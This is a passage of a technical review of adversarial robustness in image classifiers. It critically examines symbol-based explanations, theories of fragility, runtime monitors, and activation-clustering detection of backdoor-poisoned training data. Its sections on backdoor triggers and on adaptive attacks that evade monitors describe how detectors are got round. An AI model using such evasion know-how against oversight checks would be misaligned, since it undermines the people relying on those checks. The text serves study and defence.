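½ · ‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ)),

where A contains the original activations, W the concepts, U the amount of each concept in each image, and h the output layer. The KL divergence measures how far the class probabilities change after reconstruction, and λ sets how much this counts. If the divergence is 0.02, the changes in all the class probabilities add up to at most √(2 × 0.02), or 0.2.

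FACE passes the reconstruction test partly because it is trained to. Bhusal and colleagues also removed the concepts one at a time, starting with those rated most important, and measured how quickly accuracy fell. FACE did better than the earlier methods on such measures. The explanation also depends on the method. For pictures of rabbits, CRAFT rated the head as the most important concept, while FACE rated the fur on the body highest. Whether a viewer finds the head more convincing has no bearing on which feature the network uses.

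McCoy and colleagues' formula of fillers and roles has passed a demanding version of this test, but not in image classifiers. Whether a classifier's decisions depend on Lee and Vijayan's symbols is still an open question.

### One symbol or several at once

Clustering allows only one symbol per location. A sparse autoencoder instead describes each activation vector x as a sum of several features:

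x ≈ Σ_j z_j · d_j + b

Each d_j is a direction in activation space, z_j is the strength of that feature and b is a constant. Training makes the sum match x closely while keeping most of the strengths at zero. K-means is roughly the special case in which exactly one feature is active, always at strength 1.

Describing each patch with several features can take far fewer features than it would take clusters. Suppose patches vary independently in colour, texture and shape, with ten options each. A sparse autoencoder could describe them with 30 features, three active at a time, while clustering would need 1,000 clusters, one for each combination, and none would mean simply "striped". However, with clusters a person looks up only one index per patch and has no feature strengths to interpret.

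However, sparse autoencoders can miss most of the features they are meant to find. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested them on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. In the simplest setting, where all features were equally common, one popular type of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 features, while another type recovered nearly all of them. When some features were much rarer than others, the second type recovered only 43%, mostly the common ones.

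They then trained autoencoders on activations from language models and compared them with versions in which key parts stayed at or near their random starting values. These baselines did almost as well as the fully trained versions on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), which tests whether changing a feature has the intended effect on the model.

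The causal editing result also affects how to interpret tests on symbols. If changing a symbol altered a classifier's output as predicted, the decision would depend on the information in that symbol. But a different set of clusters might pass the same test, so success wouldn't prove that the network itself divides its activations that way. Korznikov and colleagues did not study image classifiers, but their approach would suit symbols well. Any test that real clusters pass should also be run on random clusters.

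### Explanations that an attacker can change

Even an accurate explanation method may fail when someone tampers with the input. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, cite earlier studies in which small perturbations misled concept-based explanations. They also describe how a network might still correctly label an altered picture "stop sign" when its internal detector for octagons no longer responds. Tests of accuracy would miss this failure because the label would be right, even though the explanation would no longer support it. The paper is a theoretical proposal and doesn't measure how often this happens.

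Concept bottleneck models first score an image on attributes with human names, such as "curved beak", and then compute the class from those scores alone, so the decision depends on attributes with stated meanings. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, argues that this design also gives an attacker a small, well-labelled target. In a model that distinguished 15 bird species by 312 attributes, changing the attribute scores by a total distance of 0.46 was enough to alter the predicted species. Sridhar reports that a new training method raised this distance to more than 4,200, with an accuracy loss of at most 2.2%.

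The second figure, 4,200, can't be the smallest change that would alter the label. Each attribute score lies between 0 and 1, so the distance between two sets of 312 scores is at most √312, or about 17.7. If changing one bird's label required a distance of 4,200, every possible set of scores would produce that label, and the model couldn't tell the species apart. The distances also measure changes to attribute scores, not pixels, and how much an attacker would have to change the picture depends on how sensitive the scores are to the pixels. The study therefore gives a reason to worry about manipulated concepts, but not much evidence that the proposed defence works.

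Unlike a concept bottleneck model, which computes its output from its concepts, ResNet18 computes its output without Lee and Vijayan's symbols. An attacker could therefore, in principle, change the symbols without changing the label, or change the label without changing the symbols. In the first case, the symbols would mislead someone who used them to understand a correct decision.

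## Why small perturbations change hidden codes

An attacker who can change each pixel by only one step out of 255 can make ResNet18 misclassify almost every photograph, so the network must amplify small changes somewhere between the pixels and the class scores. In the 2023 revision of their work on self-organising maps, Lee and Vijayan suggest that this amplification results from the way networks encode images. According to their functional telescope hypothesis, shallow layers compress varied images into very similar codes, which helps the network generalise, and deep layers then spread the codes out again, which also magnifies small perturbations.

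### Similar codes early, varied codes late

Lee and Vijayan compared the units of each block's map, which hold typical codes for that block. In ResNet18 and ResNet50, the cosine distances between units were small in the first block and larger in later ones. The codes at the centres of different classes were also much more alike in the first block than in the fourth, in all four ImageNet networks they studied and in versions of ResNet50 trained on three collections of small images.

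However, cosine distance can exaggerate how similar codes are. The codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine distance is 1. Adding 10 to every component gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), whose cosine distance is only 0.0045, although the difference between them hasn't changed. Activations in these networks are mostly zero or positive, so codes can have a large part in common that later layers can easily subtract. The summary statistics may also account for part of the difference between blocks.

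In 2019, Lee found a different pattern in a small classifier of handwritten digits. When every layer used the same similarity threshold, the early layers needed larger libraries than the late ones, so the early activation patterns were more varied. In ResNet44, the first block had the most uniform patterns, which better fits the idea that codes start out uniform and become more varied in later layers. But Lee used different thresholds for different layers of that network. If small digit classifiers are also fragile, uniform early codes aren't necessary for fragility.

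### The argument and its gaps

Lee and Vijayan's reasoning runs as follows:

1. For a very small change δ, a network f is approximately linear, which they write as f(x + δ) = f(x) + f(δ).
2. The network consists of a shallow part, which turns an image x into a code c, and a deep part, which turns c into the output.
3. The codes of different images are similar, and those of images from the same class are even more similar.
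4. Images from the same class should therefore produce similar outputs, which makes generalisation easier.
5. Because all the codes are similar, an attacker with an effective way to shift a code could easily flip the decision.

The formula in the first step is not the usual statement of local linearity. That would be

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x) · δ,

where J(x) contains the rates at which the outputs change with each pixel value at x. For the simple function f(x) = x², the true value at 3.01 is 9.0601. The usual formula gives 9 + 6 × 0.01 = 9.06, while Lee and Vijayan's gives 9 + 0.0001. For an image classifier, f(δ) would be the network's response to an almost black picture, which has little to do with how it responds to a slightly altered lion.

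The fourth step still fails with the corrected formula, because local linearity holds only for tiny changes to one image. Two photographs of lions differ by much more than that, and their codes may also be very different.

The last two steps also require the deep part of the network to behave in opposite ways. It must keep small differences between codes small to help generalisation, but enlarge them to make attacks easy. It could do both if it were insensitive to differences between images of the same class and very sensitive to differences between classes, but the similarity of the codes doesn't show that it has these sensitivities.

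Similar codes for different images make a classifier fragile only if the shallow layers shrink the differences between images more than they shrink the adversarial perturbation. If the shallow layers made all distances ten times smaller, the perturbation would shrink by the same factor, and the deep layers could undo both changes.

### What happened to the codes under attack

Lee and Vijayan tested the telescope hypothesis with a 50-step PGD attack on ResNet18 and ResNet50, using 500 ImageNet pictures. They measured how far each picture's best matching units shifted on the map.

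| Network | Unaltered pictures | Random noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 3.6% |
| ResNet50 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 6.6% |

Random noise hardly moved the codes in any block. PGD moved them very little in the first block and much further in the last.

The noise was slightly weaker than the attack. Lee and Vijayan drew it uniformly between 0 and 1/255, so it could only brighten pixels, by 0.5/255 on average, whereas PGD could move each value up or down by as much as 1/255. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 1/255 has about 1.7 times the Euclidean length of this noise. Randomly raising or lowering each value by 1/255 would have been a better control, but the difference in size is unlikely to explain why the noise caused no loss of accuracy while the attack caused near-total failure.

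The experiment is good evidence that the effect of an attack grows with depth. Some growth is inevitable, though, because any successful small attack turns a small change to the pixels into a change of class. The result therefore fits almost every theory of adversarial perturbations, including those that don't involve crowded codes.

The small movement in the first block may even count against the crowding explanation. Each map learned to cover the codes of its own block, so distances on it roughly reflect how far a code moves compared with how much photographs normally differ in that block. If the first block's codes were so crowded that a small push could make one image look like another, attacked images should have moved far across its map, but they didn't. The attack may have changed fine patterns that the summary statistics missed, in which case the experiment can't show that crowding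 was the cause.

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, used a different method and also found that the effect of a perturbation grows with depth. They studied universal perturbations, each of which is a single change that fools a classifier on many different images. They converted each layer's activations into positive shares that add up to 1 and calculated their entropy, which is high when many neurons contribute and low when a few dominate. For example, four equal shares have an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17. Attacked and normal images had similar entropies in the shallow layers of ResNet50, but attacked images had clearly lower entropy in the deep layers, which may mean that a few strong features from the perturbation outweighed those of the original image.

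How far the hidden codes move does not reliably indicate how badly a network fails. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 45 small digit classifiers, each on images altered by one of three single-step attacks. When they tested each network against the attack it had trained on, one group lost the least accuracy. Yet at the medium and higher perturbation limits, that group's hidden codes moved furthest on average across all three attacks.

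Much of this disagreement came from unequal tests. That group's own attack was weak. At one perturbation limit, it lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, while the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel value by the full limit in one step, lowered it by 23.2. Under the strongest FGSM attack, the networks trained on FGSM lost less accuracy than that group, and their codes moved less.

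### Features that the classifier ignores

In *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2019) also attribute this fragility to compression, but of a different kind. A classifier's decision depends on far fewer variables than its input contains. They argue that such a classifier can tolerate a lot of random noise and still be vulnerable to much smaller changes that an attacker chooses.

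Suppose each picture has 100 pixels, all 0 in class A and all 1 in class B. The best classifier would use the average brightness. To fool it, an attacker has to change every pixel by 0.5, a straight-line distance of 5. A classifier that looked only at the first pixel would be just as accurate on normal pictures, but changing that pixel by 0.5 would fool it. Random noise of length 2, four times as large as this attack, would change the one-pixel classifier's answer less than 1% of the time, because the noise is spread over all 100 pixels.

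Xie and colleagues prove a general version for classifiers that reduce N input values to M random weighted sums. Leaving out a term for ordinary noise, an attacker needs a perturbation of length about

√(M/N) · D,

where D is the distance from the image to the nearest genuine example of the target class. Random noise only becomes dangerous at a length of about D. With ResNet18's 150,528 input values and 512 final averages, √(M/N) is about 0.06. However, ResNet18 doesn't compute random sums, and Xie and colleagues accept that linear compression may be a poor model of practical systems.

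The number of variables can't be the whole explanation either. In the toy example, average brightness is also a single number, yet the classifier that uses it is as robust as possible. Robustness depends on whether the classifier measures inputs along the direction in which the classes differ.

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) make this more precise in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural network classifiers*. They compare the direction that most changes the class scores with the direction from an image to the nearest example of another class. If θ is the angle between these directions, the network is roughly |cos θ| times as robust as the best possible classifier, provided the scores are about equally sensitive everywhere between the image and that example. Cos θ is 0.1 for the one-pixel classifier, which matches the ratio of 0.5 to 5, and 1 for the classifier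 that uses average brightness.

Gao and colleagues prove that, for some kinds of random data and linear networks, robustness can be as low as about 1/√d of the best possible, where d is the number of input values. They also trained small non-linear networks with 12 inputs and estimated their robustness at about 33% of the best possible, close to 1/√12 (about 29%).

Their evidence from real images is more limited. For handwritten digits, they blanked out part of a 7 until it looked like a 1, then compared this change with the smallest attack they could find that had the same effect on the classifier. In five examples, the attack was 13% to 41% as large as the blanking. The classifier had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, the same basic layout as the digit classifier in which Lee found varied early layers. So that kind of network seems fragile without a telescope.

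For ImageNet, Gao and colleagues used only four photographs of English springer spaniels, each paired with the most similar photograph of an Afghan hound. The attacks were about 3% as long as the distance between the paired photographs. But the photographs also differ in background, pose and lighting, so an ideal classifier might change its answer well before one picture had become the other. The theory predicted attack sizes within about 20% of the measured values for two of the spaniel photographs, but only 42% and 64% of the measured values for the other two.

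This theory suggests a defence that works in the opposite direction from symbols, from the label back to the input. *Trust but Verify* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2019) takes the classifier's label and uses a generative model to find the genuine example of that class closest to the input. If that example is unusually far from the input, the label is suspect. If a perturbation made the classifier label a picture of a tiger "bookcase", the check would catch it because the picture would still look nothing like a bookcase. The check needs a good model of what every class can look like, which is hard to build for photographs.

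### Non-robust features and superposition

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial examples are not bugs, they are features* (2019) that adversarial vulnerability comes from the data. Images contain patterns that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can alter, and training for accuracy encourages a network to use them. Lee and Vijayan consider their own findings compatible with this view and suggest that compressed codes make it easier for networks to generalise from such patterns.

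Gao and colleagues disagree that the data are to blame. They cite work in which networks trained on supposedly robust features were still highly fragile under stronger attacks. In a University of Iowa (2026) announcement of their results, co-author Ziqing Lu attributes the fragility to networks using only a small subset of the meaningful features.

The two views are closer than they appear in this dispute. In the toy example, the first pixel is a non-robust feature when a classifier uses it alone, but together with the other 99 pixels it forms a robust one. Removing the first pixel from the training data wouldn't help if the network then relied on the second. Gao and colleagues similarly argue that a non-robust feature may be one part of a robust one.

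A third theory involves superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. If 20 unrelated features each overlap with "jaguar" by 0.1, activating all of them at a strength of 0.5 adds 1.0 to the network's measured strength of "jaguar", even though the picture looks no more like a jaguar. An attacker could therefore combine many small, harmless-looking changes.

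Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, cites several papers from 2025 and 2026 that link adversarial vulnerability to such interference. According to one of them, attack-resistant models have less superposition because they represent fewer features, and most of the features they drop are non-robust. If so, superposition and non-robust features could be parts of the same explanation. But another paper found that training on attacked inputs can increase the number of features.

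In Elimadi's own experiment, the language model GPT-2 Small had 26% fewer active sparse-autoencoder features after adversarial training, on a task that involved identifying names. This fits the idea that robust models use fewer features, but it doesn't show that superposition causes fragility in image classifiers.

### Concentrated weights

The best experimental evidence that a form of compression makes networks fragile concerns their weights. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) study networks that are easy to compress because a few neurons or directions dominate each layer.

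A layer stretches its input by different factors in different directions, and the squares of these factors add up to the sum of its squared weights. A layer with 400 factors of 1 has a total of 400 and makes no perturbation longer. The same total could come from four factors of 10, with the rest zero, and an attacker could then make a perturbation ten times longer by aiming it along one of those four directions.

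Barsbey and colleagues tested this by adding a training penalty that concentrated the weights in fewer directions, while keeping the total size of the weights constant. On handwritten digits, accuracy under attack fell sharply as the penalty increased. The perturbations also aligned more closely with the dominant directions and changed the hidden representation more, relative to its size. More concentrated weights reduced robustness in ResNet18 and image transformers too, and training on attacked images did not remove the effect.

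They also increased the total size of the weights without concentrating them. This made the networks more vulnerable to ordinary attacks but not to universal perturbations, whereas concentrating the weights increased both kinds of vulnerability. One would expect this difference if concentration creates directions that an attacker can exploit on any image.

Unlike Lee and Vijayan, Barsbey and colleagues changed the supposed cause and measured the effect. A comparable test of the telescope would train networks with more and less similar early codes and compare their robustness. The results on weights can't replace that test, because concentrated weights and similar codes are different properties. The evidence on compressing networks is also mixed. Barsbey and colleagues cite several studies in which sparse networks were more robust, and one in which moderate sparsity helped but too much did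 harm.

### How compression can be both cause and filter

Lee and Vijayan attribute fragility to compressed codes, yet they also compress activations into symbols to defend against attacks. These ideas are compatible because the two kinds of compression are different.

| Source | What gets compressed | Proposed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Vijayan, telescope | Differences between images' early codes | Makes attacks easier |
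| Gao and colleagues | The differences between classes that affect the decision | Makes attacks easier |
| Barsbey and colleagues | The weights, into a few dominant directions | Makes attacks easier |
| Evans and colleagues, JPEG after the attack | Detail in the attacked picture | Removes part of the attack |
| Lee and Vijayan, symbols | Late activations, to the nearest cluster | Removes noise |

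The fourth row comes from *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026), which tests both effects with ordinary image compression. On CIFAR-100, FGSM reduced ResNet18's accuracy from 79.3% to 23.4%. Saving the attacked pictures as JPEGs raised it to 45.9%, because JPEG discards fine detail, including some of the perturbation. Compressing the pictures before the attack instead reduced accuracy to 8.5%. Evans and colleagues argue that compression moves images closer to the border between classes, so a later attack has less distance to cover.

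The evidence for the harmful effect is weaker than these figures suggest. Elsewhere in the paper, accuracy under FGSM without compression is 10.0% instead of 23.4%, which reduces the difference to less than two points. Under PGD, ResNet18 was more accurate when the pictures were compressed first (4.7% against 0.01%). The default settings also let attacks on compressed pictures change each pixel value by up to 0.02, compared with 2/255, or about 0.008, for ordinary PGD. The protective effect is larger, but the attacker in that test did not account for the JPEG step. An attacker who did could put the perturbation into detail that JPEG keeps.

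Rounding an activation to a symbol removes any perturbation that keeps it within the same cluster, but amplifies one that pushes it just across a cluster border into a full change of symbol.

Larger movements are more likely to cross a border, so the telescope experiment is discouraging. The fourth block's symbols predict the class best, but the attack also moved the codes furthest there. In ResNet18's first block, the codes barely moved, but symbols from that block usually give the wrong class even for normal images. If fourth-block symbols still resist an attack better than the network's own answer does, the attack may have moved the activations a long way without crossing many cluster borders, or it may have been aimed only at the output layer.

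## Disagreement between symbols and outputs as a warning

If an attack changes a classifier's answer but leaves most hidden activations in their usual clusters, the symbols and the answer will disagree. A program monitoring the classifier could use this disagreement as a warning without knowing which is right. It can check whether the symbols from different layers indicate the same class, and whether they match the class that the network outputs.

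Either check can fail while the other passes. The table shows the classes that the symbols in three layers might indicate for four photographs of lions.

| Photograph | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, unaltered | lion | lion | lion | lion |
| Blurred, unaltered | Pekinese | cougar | lion | lion |
| Attack changes only the output | lion | lion | lion | bookcase |
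| Attack changes everything | bookcase | bookcase | bookcase | bookcase |

For the blurred lion, the symbols from different layers indicate different classes, although the fourth layer's symbols match the output. When an attack changes only the output, the layers' symbols still match each other but not the output. If an attack changes the output and every layer's symbols to the same wrong class, comparing the layers with each other or with the output won't detect it.

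### Agreement between layers

Lee measured agreement between layers in 2019. Each layer's library network gives every class a score, and softmax turns the scores of layer i into a list of positive values, p_i. An image's consistency is the average cosine similarity over all N pairs of layers:

C = (1/N) · Σ_{i>j} (p_i · p_j) / (‖p_i‖ · ‖p_j‖)

With two classes, a layer with values (0.9, 0.1) has a similarity of 0.99 to a layer with (0.8, 0.2), but only 0.35 to one with (0.2, 0.8).

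Lee expected training to make the layers consistent with each other, and unusual inputs to disrupt that consistency. The test used 200 normal images and 200 images attacked with PGD from each of two datasets, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was generally above 0.7. At 0.7, an attacked image would look more consistent than a normal one in 30% of pairs. With 200 images per group, chance could shift the AUROC by about 0.05 in either direction.

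Part of this result may come from earlier layers disagreeing with the network's answer, because Lee also built a library for the output layer. ResNet44 had five libraries, so four of the ten pairs compared an earlier part of the network with its output layer. Repeating the test without that library would show how much the hidden layers disagree among themselves. When consistency is low, Lee suggests consulting another network or a person, or retraining the network.

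### The expected symbol score

In 2024, Lee and Vijayan introduced a score that works with either kind of consistency. The expected symbol score of a class j in one layer is

ESS(j) = (1/9) · Σ_q P(j | S_q),

where S₁ to S₉ are the region's symbols and P(j | S_q) comes from the correlation map. This is the same average that produces the symbol-based prediction, except that the user states the class beforehand. It is again roughly the fraction of symbols that favour the class. If seven symbols favour lion and two favour cougar, the score is about 0.78 for lion, 0.22 for cougar and 0 for bookcase.

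Lee and Vijayan first used the score to flag likely errors. The fourth layer's score for the class its symbols favoured was significantly higher when the network's answer was correct. Combining the scores from all four layers, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, gave a similar AUROC to the fourth layer alone. This method gives large scores the most weight, so with scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the fourth layer contributes 73% of the sum of squares.

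They did not compare the score with the network's highest softmax value, a common measure of confidence that requires no clustering. It is therefore unclear whether the symbols provide any information about likely errors beyond what the output layer provides.

Lee and Vijayan again used 18 classes from NINCO, which was chosen to fall outside ImageNet's classes, as unfamiliar images. Any class predicted from the fourth layer's symbols must be wrong for such an image, and they expected the first three layers to give that class little support. The scores separated these images well from ordinary test images. However, the true class names helped to locate the unfamiliar objects, and a monitor in real use wouldn't have those names.

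The symbols also cover only 78 of the network's 1,000 classes. An ImageNet classifier is trained to recognise teapots, for example, but their activations might fit poorly with symbols derived from animals, vehicles, furniture and the like. A monitor could therefore raise many false alarms on the other 922 classes, which the test didn't include.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images and showed that it would still miss some of a classifier's errors. When the unfamiliar images came from new classes, the detector's median recall (the share of the classifier's errors that it caught) was below 93%, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. Such a detector can also reject correct answers. In one example, a classifier still got 80% of artificially brightened images right, and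 a detector that treated them all as unfamiliar would have discarded those answers.

### Why the choice of class matters for attacks

Lee and Vijayan then attacked images from the 78 classes with AutoAttack, at their usual limit of 0.03, and combined the scores from all four layers. When they used the class that the symbols favoured, the AUROC was close to 0.5, no better than guessing. When they used the class that the network output, the scores of normal and attacked images differed significantly in all four networks.

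The lion with seven lion symbols shows how this can happen.

| Photograph | Class favoured by symbols | Its score | Network's output | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | lion | 0.78 | lion | 0.78 |
| Attacked | lion | 0.78 | bookcase | 0 |

The score for the symbols' own class measures only how well the symbols agree with each other, so it would stay the same whether the attack left the symbols unchanged or moved seven of them from lion to bookcase. The AUROC of 0.5 can't distinguish these cases. Lee and Vijayan favour the first explanation because the symbols still predicted the original class. This is somewhat surprising, since they had reported in *Generalization ability and Vulnerabilities to adversarial perturbations* (2022) that attacks change the hidden codes in all four layers.

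The successful version of the test left out many of the attacked images. The correlation map has columns for only 78 classes, so Lee and Vijayan kept only the regions from images that the network assigned to one of those classes.

| Network | Normal regions | Attacked regions | Attacked as a share of normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 4,002 | 1,161 | 29% |
| ResNet50 | 4,320 | 1,432 | 33% |
| VGG19 | 3,989 | 1,015 | 25% |
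| DenseNet121 | 4,133 | 765 | 19% |

If the normal and attacked sets started at about the same size, most of the attacked images dropped out because their new label was outside the 78 classes. The result doesn't cover those images. Testing them would require symbols and a correlation map for all 1,000 classes.

The result also doesn't show how many false alarms to expect. The simplest rule would be to warn whenever the symbols and the network predict different classes. If ResNet18 is right on 86% of normal images and its symbols on 80%, the two disagree on between 6% and 34% of them. Some of these warnings would usefully catch ordinary mistakes, but the rule couldn't distinguish mistakes from attacks.

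A second classifier would be a good baseline. Even without symbols, ResNet50 might often disagree with ResNet18 on images altered to fool ResNet18. The attacks in this experiment targeted only the network's output, which would give the symbols and a second classifier the same advantage.

### Boxes around clusters

Other monitors compare clusters of activations with the network's answer more directly. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) describes one designed to detect images from new classes. For each class, the monitor collects the hidden activations of correctly classified training images and divides them into clusters with k-means, adding clusters until another one barely improves the fit. It then draws a box around each cluster by recording every neuron's lowest and highest value. It accepts the network's answer for a new image only if the image's activations fall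 inside one of the predicted class's boxes.

In a small example from the paper, a layer has two neurons and each class has one box.

| Class | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 to 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.51 |
| B | 0 to 0.04 | 0.27 to 0.39 |

If the network predicts B and the activations are (0.02, 0.35), the monitor accepts the prediction. It rejects (0.20, 0.40), which lies in neither box. It also rejects (0.40, 0.50) if the prediction is B, because those activations lie in A's box.

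The boxes can reject activations that are unlike anything in the training data. Lee and Vijayan's method can't do this directly, because it assigns every vector to the nearest cluster centre, however far away. A vector unlike the training data therefore still gets an ordinary symbol, and the monitor has to rely on the nine symbols being inconsistent.

A class needs several boxes if its activations lie in separate regions. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) gives an example in which four correctly classified images form two small groups, with two misclassified images between them. A single box around the four correct images would also contain both errors, but two boxes, one around each group, contain neither. The method also keeps separate boxes for the errors, so it can detect activations that resemble earlier mistakes.

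Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitor by training networks on some of a dataset's classes and treating the rest as new. Checking an image took less than a millisecond. A user can enlarge the boxes to reduce false alarms, but the monitor then misses more images from new classes. For handwritten digits with five known and five new classes, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all the false alarms. Traffic signs had too few training images per class, so they needed a coarser clustering and boxes enlarged by 10%.

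False alarms could be a bigger problem in wide layers. Suppose each neuron's range covers 99.9% of its values on normal images, and the neurons vary independently. Monitoring a layer of 40 neurons, the size of one that Henzinger and colleagues monitored, would then raise a false alarm on about 4% of normal images. With the 512 averages of ResNet18, the rate would be about 40%. Real neurons are correlated, which would lower both figures.

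Guérin and colleagues later tested a version with one box per class and no clustering. Their 54 test scenarios included new classes, altered pictures and adversarial attacks. On average, the monitor caught 75% of the classifiers' errors, and 68% of its warnings concerned actual errors. Leaving misclassified training images out of the boxes, as Henzinger and colleagues had done, raised the share of errors caught to 77% and left the share of correct warnings at 68%. The test did not measure how much clustering would have helped.

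### Nearest neighbours in a compressed space

*Deep Latent Defence* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar check designed specifically for adversarial attacks. It adds small encoders to networks trained on attacked images. These encoders compress the activations of the early layers into codes of 10 or 100 numbers. Training pulls the codes of images from the same class together and pushes those of different classes at least a set distance apart.

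For a new image, the monitor finds the ten training images with the nearest codes at each encoder and counts how many have a different label from the network's output. If the network classifies the image as a 3 but eight of the ten neighbours are labelled 5, the count is 8. The monitor warns if the counts from all the encoders add up to more than a threshold. The neighbour count adapts an earlier method, deep k-nearest neighbours, and replaces Lee and Vijayan's clusters and correlation map.

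Zizzo and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, which changes the network's answer and pushes the image's codes towards the centre of the wrong class. The table shows the share of attacked images that the network classified correctly and the share that it either classified correctly or flagged.

| Images and attack | Correct | Correct or flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, PGD | 91.2% | 97.6% | 0.99 |
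| Handwritten digits, adaptive | 92.7% | 95.6% | 0.98 |
| House numbers, PGD | 22.6% | 79.7% | 0.91 |
| House numbers, adaptive | 28.9% | 51.3% | 0.81 |

For photographs of house numbers, the adaptive attack fooled the network without being flagged by the monitor on nearly half of the images. A better attack might succeed more often, since this one aimed only at the centre of a class and not at the actual neighbours. The monitor also flagged 10% of normal house numbers and 2% of normal digits. The network had misclassified about four in ten of those flagged house numbers anyway.

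Zizzo and colleagues placed their encoders in the first two or three layers because encoders in deeper layers added little. They explain that an attacked image looks increasingly like the wrong class as it passes through the network. This is hard to reconcile with Lee and Vijayan's finding that even the fourth block's symbols still indicate the original class. The networks and attacks were different, but if Zizzo and colleagues' explanation also holds for ResNet18, late symbols should be unlikely to reveal a disagreement with the output.

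### Clusters in poisoned training data

Clusters can also reveal tampering with the training data. In a backdoor attack, someone adds training images that contain a trigger and have the wrong label. For example, stop signs with a yellow sticky note might have the label "speed limit". The network then works normally except on stop signs with such a note.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a backdoored network would give real speed-limit signs and altered stop signs the same label for different reasons, and that its last hidden layer would show the difference. For each class, they compressed each image's activations to ten numbers and used k-means to divide the images into two clusters. When 10% of the training images in each class of handwritten digits were poisoned, this separated poisoned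 from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Clustering activations was 100% accurate on traffic signs and film reviews.

But k-means divides a clean class in two as well, so the method needs a further test to avoid false alarms. Chen and colleagues tried three:

- **Cluster size.** Poisoned images should form a small cluster, whereas clean classes usually split more evenly. However, one poisoned class split 29% to 71%, and two clean ones split 30% to 70%.
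- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well separated two clusters are, with 1 as the best possible value. Poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33 and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11, so the ranges overlap.
- **Retraining.** They trained a new network without the suspicious cluster and used it to classify the images they had left out. It mostly gave clean images their stated label and poisoned ones a different label. This worked in every case they tested, but training another network takes much more computation.

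Later studies found cases where the clusters were less useful. According to the survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 images are hard to separate when the trigger is a single pixel. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied the silhouette test to triggers that work on networks nobody has poisoned. The scores of image sets with and without triggers overlapped, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than those with triggers. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) notes that an attacker who knows about this type of defence can design poisoned images whose activations don't form a separate cluster.

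### Clusters of positions

*SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) uses clustering to detect adversarial patches, which are visible patterns that an attacker can print and stick on an object. It sums the feature maps of the first convolutional layer into a single grid, marks every position whose activation exceeds some fraction of the grid's maximum, and groups neighbouring marked positions with the DBSCAN algorithm. SpaNN therefore clusters locations within one image, not similar codes from different images.

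The method repeats this at 20 thresholds, from 0% to 95% of the maximum. At each one, it records the number of marked positions, the number of clusters and two measures of how spread out the clusters are. A small network then learns to predict from these 80 numbers whether an image contains a patch. Using many thresholds makes it harder for an attacker to design a patch that looks normal at all of them.

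SpaNN doesn't compare anything with the classifier's answer, so it can also detect patches that don't change that answer. On ImageNet pictures with one, two or four patches, its accuracy was between 96% and 98%. If it made errors equally often on clean and attacked pictures, it would raise a false alarm on about one clean picture in 30. For object detectors, which locate and name objects, its accuracy ranged from 85% to 96%. A version trained without examples of patches was 94% to 95% accurate on ImageNet.

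These results probably don't apply to small perturbations spread across the whole image. A patch produces strong activations in one place from the first layer onwards, whereas Lee and Vijayan found that small perturbations hardly changed the codes in the first block.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues also optimised patches to evade SpaNN. The better a patch evaded SpaNN, the less effectively it hid people from the object detector, and this effectiveness fell faster than SpaNN's detection rate. They ran this adaptive test only on person detection, not on image classifiers.

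## Whether symbols keep the right class under attack

When an attack makes a classifier label a lion "bookcase", the symbols from its last block may still point to a lion. Lee and Vijayan propose using them to recover the right answer. Their reasoning amounts to this:

1. The attack changes the network's output to a wrong class.
2. The fourth layer's symbols still indicate the true class.
3. Reading the class from the symbols therefore restores the right answer.

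The conclusion depends on the second premise, which can be true for one attack and false for another. The symbols work as a defence only if that premise holds for nearly every permitted change to the image, including changes chosen by an attacker who knows about the symbols.

### The test with AutoAttack

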